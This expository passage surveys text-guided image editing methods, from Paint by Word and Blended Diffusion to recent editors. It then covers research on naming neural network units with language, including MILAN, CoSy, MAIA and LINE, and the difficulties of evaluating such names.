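Avrahami and colleagues asked 35 people to rate edits from 1 to 5, using the pictures and descriptions printed in *Paint by Word*, including the blue fire truck. Besides the published results, the test included an editor they built themselves and called PaintByWord++. Despite its name, its design differs from the original in important ways. Its generator is VQGAN, trained on ImageNet, and VQGAN's encoder allows it to accept photographs. It searches with Adam alone for 500 steps, without CMA-ES. It keeps the masked CLIP score from Paint by Word and the rule that only the numbers under the mask may change. "Penalty only" in the table is the diffusion model with the weight of 1,000.

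| Mean rating out of 5 | Realism | Background kept | Match to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint by Word | 3.31 | 3.25 | 3.14 |
| PaintByWord++ | 1.94 | 3.37 | 3.01 |
| Penalty only | 3.50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| Blended Diffusion | 3.93 | 4.73 | 4.63 |

Avrahami and colleagues report that Blended Diffusion's lead over each of the others is statistically significant on all three questions. The lead on background is convincing even without the ratings, because the method copies the background from the original. The other two leads are less certain. The test shows that these raters preferred Blended Diffusion's pictures for six edits, but a different six might have given different margins. Blended Diffusion also had more attempts, since Avrahami and colleagues generated 64 versions of an edit, ranked them with CLIP and chose from the top ten by eye. For Paint by Word, they had only the published pictures.

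The scores for PaintByWord++ are a poor guide to the original Paint by Word. The two perform about equally well on background and text, but PaintByWord++ does much worse on realism. The cause may be VQGAN or the use of Adam alone, which had also produced less realistic birds. The figure of 1.94 is for PaintByWord++, not Paint by Word.

Blended Diffusion still relied on CLIP's score for a cut-out of the image, so it could put natural-looking but enormous grapes next to a leopard. When asked for a "rubber toy", it sometimes drew a sign with the word "rubber" on it, because CLIP also responds to written words.

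### Editing with models that take text directly

*Blended Latent Diffusion* (Avrahami, Fried and Lischinski, 2023) presents an editor about ten times faster than the same three researchers' earlier one, and credits Paint by Word as the first method for local editing with free text. The new editor uses a diffusion model that learned from captioned images and takes the description as an input, so it no longer needs CLIP to steer the edit. This removes the search for a high CLIP score, which was the main source of adversarial images.

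The model works on a compressed version of the picture, an eighth as wide and an eighth as high. Compression loses detail, so faces and lettering outside the mask could change slightly. The researchers corrected this by adjusting the decompression network separately for each photograph. GANPaint had adjusted its generator's late layers to address the same problem.

More recent editors take the existing picture as an input along with the words. Qwen (2025), the model group at the Chinese company Alibaba, described such a design for Qwen-Image-Edit, which builds on an image model with 20 billion parameters. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, extracts what the picture shows, and this helps with changes of meaning. The software also passes the picture to an encoder that records what it looks like, which helps with keeping or changing its appearance. Paint by Word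 had no counterpart to the vision-language model, since CLIP received only the area under the mask.

Users now often don't need a mask to edit an image. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people use its image models to make more than 3 billion pictures a week. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI launches Images 2.5 with faster editing tools*, reports that the new model is more reliable at changing one part of an image without altering other details, and that users can attach comments to an image to direct an edit. Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, gave the model a line chart and asked it, using words alone, to add a raccoon scientist studying the chart. The model returned the chart with a raccoon in a lab coat sitting in front.

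Painting over a region is still an option in some later editors. Ideogram, an image-generation company, released version 4.6 of its model on 19 November 2026 with a tool called Precise Edit, which takes a typed instruction and an optional mask. According to Ideogram's *The Precise Edit Upgrade*, the tool can edit images up to 8K at their original resolution.

The testing company Rapidata now ranks image editors on a series of edits to one image, where small unwanted changes can build up. Ideogram 4.6 leads with 1,892 points, compared with 1,866 for its predecessor and 1,805 for Seedream 5.5. Each score has a margin of error of about 30 points, so the two Ideogram models may be level.

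## Using language to name what a network represents

Editing a picture by typing a description reveals little about the network that made it. From 2021 onwards, Torralba and several of his co-authors also looked for words to describe something inside a network. *GAN Dissection* had taken its names from a fixed list. Three later systems from the same circle of researchers allow any words, so they can name far more, but their names are harder to check.

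### Directions for single words

Seven months after *Paint by Word*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) built a dictionary for a generator in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*. Each entry pairs a word, such as "snow" or "festive", with a direction in the generator's latent space, and moving along that direction should make the picture snowier or more festive. Bau and Torralba co-wrote both papers, and both papers used BigGAN trained on Places. But the later paper does not cite the earlier one, so there is no documented evidence that one grew out of the other.

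A random change to z tends to alter many things in a picture at once, so the team first searched, without using language, for directions that disturb a chosen layer of the generator as little as possible. They found 20 for each of 64 latent vectors, or 1,280 in all. They applied every direction to four types of scene (a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and a medina, or outdoor market) and paid Mechanical Turk workers to describe how each picture changed. The 5,120 descriptions contained 2,800 different terms, of which 1,372 occurred more than once.

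Most descriptions mention several changes. To give each word its own direction, Schwettmann and colleagues assume that the directions for the separate words add up:

$$d(\text{tall red building})\approx e(\text{tall})+e(\text{red})+e(\text{building})$$

Here d is the direction that the worker saw, and the three e's are unknown. If this were the only description, the regression would give all three words the same direction. Suppose that another worker describes a different direction as "red door". The direction for "red" must now help to account for both changes, so it shifts towards what they have in common. "Tall" and "building" stay identical until some description contains one without the other. The regression solves for all the words at once:

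$$\min_{e}\;\sum_i\Big\|\,d_i-\sum_{j\in S_i}e_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\|e_j\|^2$$

$S_i$ is the set of words in description $i$. The first term measures how far the sums are from the directions that people saw. The second keeps the word directions short, so that a word used only a few times does not get a large effect by chance. The researchers acknowledge that addition is only an approximation, because "red" means a different colour in "red hair" and "red brick".

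To test the dictionary, they showed people a picture and four altered versions, and asked which alteration matched a given word. On new pictures of a scene type that the descriptions had covered, people were right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People were best at matching colours. In kitchens, everyone recognised "red" and "blue", but only 13% of answers were right for "table" and "angle".

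Accuracy fell to 39% when a direction learned from one type of scene was applied to another. The paper's text describes this as success "a majority of the time", but its table contradicts that, although 39% is well above chance. For pairs of words, the researchers averaged the two words' directions, and people chose the right picture 44% of the time. That test was harder than the others because two of the three wrong pictures also used one of the right words.

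A direction that works on new pictures shows that the generator responds consistently to the same change in z. This is better evidence about the generator than a single Paint by Word edit, which may depend on values that suit only one image. But people chose the words by looking at the output, and the test does not require a direction to change only what its word names. A picture edited with a "snow" direction that also moved the camera could still be chosen over three pictures without snow. The dictionary also doesn't identify the units that produce the snow.

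### MILAN and phrases for units

MILAN again describes single units, generating a phrase for each one. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a unit in a scene classifier that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. A list of objects would have entries for grass and for animals, but none for the combination.

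MILAN represents a unit u by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. It then searches for the text t that has the highest pointwise mutual information with those regions, $R_u$:

$$\mathrm{MILAN}(u)=\arg\max_{t}\;\big[\log p(t\mid R_u)-\log p(t)\big]$$

The first term is high if a person would be likely to describe these regions with t. The second subtracts the likelihood that a person would use t for any unit, which counts against vague phrases. In practice, Hernandez and colleagues multiply the second term by 0.2, because the full penalty discourages common words such as "the" and produces awkward phrases. The probabilities in this example are invented:

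| Description | Probability given the regions | Probability for any unit | First term only | Score with weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.10 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −1.70 |
| grass near animals | 0.05 | 0.001 | −3.00 | −1.61 |

An ordinary captioning program, which uses only the first term, would choose "animals". The second term tips the balance towards the more specific phrase.

MILAN estimates both probabilities with networks trained on human descriptions. Mechanical Turk workers wrote 60,000 of them, three for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, including BigGAN. For the main evaluation, Hernandez and colleagues left one network out of the training data and compared MILAN's phrases for that network's units with what people had written. They used BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38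 on four image classifiers, while the fixed labels of *Network Dissection* scored between 0.21 and 0.25. MILAN still made some mistakes, such as describing a unit that responded to brass instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes".

The names also helped repair a network. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct answer written in a corner. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test photographs with random words in the corner. MILAN's descriptions of 300 units mentioned text, words or letters, and deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 points. Deleting units ranked in the same way, but without regard to their descriptions, raised it by less than one point. The researchers had used the test photographs to decide how many units to delete. When they made that decision without the test photographs, the gain was 3.1 points. The repair is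 stronger evidence than the comparison with human phrases, because it depends on what the units do in the network.

### When a fluent description is wrong

A high BERTScore means that MILAN describes the 15 images that most activate a unit much as a person would. But both descriptions are based only on those images, so they could match and still miss what the unit responds to. If all 15 images show dogs on grass, "dogs" and "grass" are equally good captions.

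In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) proposed a direct way to check a unit's description. Their program gives the description to an image generator, feeds the resulting pictures to the network and compares the unit's response to them with its response to ordinary photographs. The score is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more strongly than a random photograph does, so a useless description scores about 0.5. They checked the test on output units, whose correct names are known because each stands for one class. The true names scored 0.98 or 0.99, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

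MILAN, which can write any phrase as a description, scored between 0.44 and 0.65 on six networks, which is close to guessing. Two methods that choose names from a list did much better. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.78 to 0.95, and INVERT scored 0.73 to 0.96. Part of MILAN's low score may reflect the difficulty of generating images from descriptions such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and even "nothing". But those descriptions are also of little use to a person who wants to know what a unit detects.

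CoSy is also limited, because it tests whether images that match a description activate a unit, but not whether the description is complete. It would give "dogs" a high score for a unit that responds to both dogs and trains, because pictures of dogs activate that unit.

### MAIA and editing as an experiment

The natural next step was to run such checks while looking for the name instead of afterwards. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), with Torralba as last author, introduced MAIA in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. MAIA does this with GPT-4V, a vision-language model that writes and runs small programs. Earlier agents could experiment only with text. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, they failed to describe almost half of a set of test functions accurately.

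MAIA usually begins with the 15 photographs that activate a unit most. If they show pets in bow ties, MAIA can use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a picture of a child in a bow tie and test whether the pet matters. It can also use an editor called InstructPix2Pix to replace a bow tie with a plain shirt, then measure how much the unit's response drops. It repeats such experiments until it settles on a description.

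MAIA edits images with text to run experiments. Like a Paint by Word user, an experimenter wants to change one thing and keep the rest the same. But Paint by Word changes numbers inside the generator to obtain a picture, while MAIA changes a picture to see what happens inside another network. MAIA's experiments can show what makes a unit respond, but not what the unit then contributes to the output. The ablations in *GAN Dissection* measured how units affect the output.

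Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA describe 100 units in each of three networks, including the image half of CLIP. To test how well each description predicted a unit's responses, they had a language model use it to choose seven prompts that should activate the unit and seven that should not, from a pool of 42. DALL-E 3 then drew the pictures. The pool included prompts based on rival descriptions, which makes incomplete descriptions easier to catch. For example, a unit labelled "trains" that also responds to dogs may react to a dog picture chosen as neutral. MAIA's descriptions predicted responses better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as those of human experts with the same tools.

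Nobody knows the correct description of a real unit, so the team also built 85 artificial units, using an object detector to make each respond to a stated concept, such as stripes, or dogs, but only when there is a leash. Judges saw the true concept and two descriptions and chose the closer one. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the human experts' in 53%. MAIA and the experts were therefore about equally good, though the comparisons don't measure how often either was right.

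MAIA has helped with at least one practical problem, a classifier that had learned to recognise dog breeds partly from their backgrounds. MAIA tested 50 of the classifier's units and picked 22 that seemed to respond to the dog itself. With a new final layer that used only those units, accuracy on pictures with the backgrounds changed rose from 73.1% to 83.7%. Choosing 22 units with a standard statistical method gave 75.7%.

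Rott Shaham and colleagues reported failures in both MAIA's tools and its reasoning. InstructPix2Pix sometimes left an object in place, removed the wrong one or altered too much of the picture. Stable Diffusion might draw a flag when asked for a flagpole without one. If an edit changes more than it should, a drop in the unit's response may have nothing to do with the bow tie. MAIA was also prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from very few pictures. To reduce the bias, it could ask a new instance of GPT-4V that had no access to the earlier experiments to describe the results. The researchers still considered human supervision necessary.

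### Newer tests of automatic names

Better models and tools have since replaced those in MAIA. The software in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's and can use newer models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even with better components, researchers still need a way to judge the names. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), they have not agreed on a measure, and papers often use different ones without a theoretical justification.

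*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a simpler system than MAIA, shows that the choice matters. A small language model proposes a name for a unit, and the system generates five pictures matching that name and records the unit's average response. The language model then proposes another name based on the scores so far, for ten rounds in all. In one case, the name changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly. LINE's names average 0.95 on the CoSy test across six networks, higher than those of the three other methods compared.

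That result is not fully independent evidence for LINE, because LINE searches for names whose generated pictures activate the unit, and CoSy gives such names high scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured the correlation between a unit's responses to images and the images' similarity to the name, as scored by a network like CLIP. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1. LINE's averages ranged from about 0.03 to 0.08, and another method did better on two of the six networks. The values are low partly because most images have little to do with any one name. Still, they suggest that a name can predict a unit's strongest responses but explain very little of its behaviour on other images.

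Human explanations are not a reliable standard for judging automated ones either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, including Torralba, tested an agent on parts of language models that researchers had already explained in print. The agent designed its own experiments, but it matched the published explanations no better than a system that read a fixed set of results once. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind both, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published findings. Some of the findings were also doubtful. Researchers had labelled one component a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before, but in 150 samples of text it gave that token the most attention only 42% of the time.

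Haklay and colleagues propose a test that does not require known correct answers. It checks whether components that supposedly do the same job can replace one another. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents a way to give each unit a set of possible concepts instead of a single name, with a statistical guarantee of how often such sets include the right one.

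The problem persists in current uses of MAIA. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build image classifiers that decide using a small set of visual concepts, 34 on average for one ten-class task. They name the concepts with OpenMAIA, an open-source version that Torralba co-authored, which generates and edits test images with the FLUX models. Testing a few dozen concepts this way is feasible, but testing thousands would take too many resources.

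One concept was named "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet". It responded consistently to mechanical fixtures with handles, and several of the pictures more plausibly showed parts of a chainsaw. The name was specific and fluent, and a person had to look at the pictures to see that it was too narrow. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a human check every name, and write that verification of MAIA's naming "remains open". Such an error does not affect the classifier's accuracy, because the naming happens after the software has chosen the concepts, but it could mislead anyone who relies on the names to understand a decision.

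### Whether to name single units

The concepts in AnyBottle come from a sparse autoencoder rather than from single units. This extra network describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case 12 out of 8,192 for each image patch. Researchers usually add this step because a single unit may respond to unrelated things. Hernandez and colleagues found one that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes, so any single concept would be a poor name for it.

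Zaigrajew and colleagues write that units often respond to several concepts, so LINE keeps the score of every name it tries, not only the highest. A user can then see whether a unit responds to more than one concept.

Such mixed units may matter less than the others. When Hernandez and colleagues deleted units whose descriptions combined very different words, an image classifier lost less accuracy than when they deleted units at random. But even a unit with one clear role may do little alone. In *GAN Dissection*, the researchers made a church generator draw doors by switching on 20 units together, so naming each unit accurately would still not explain how they combine to make a door.
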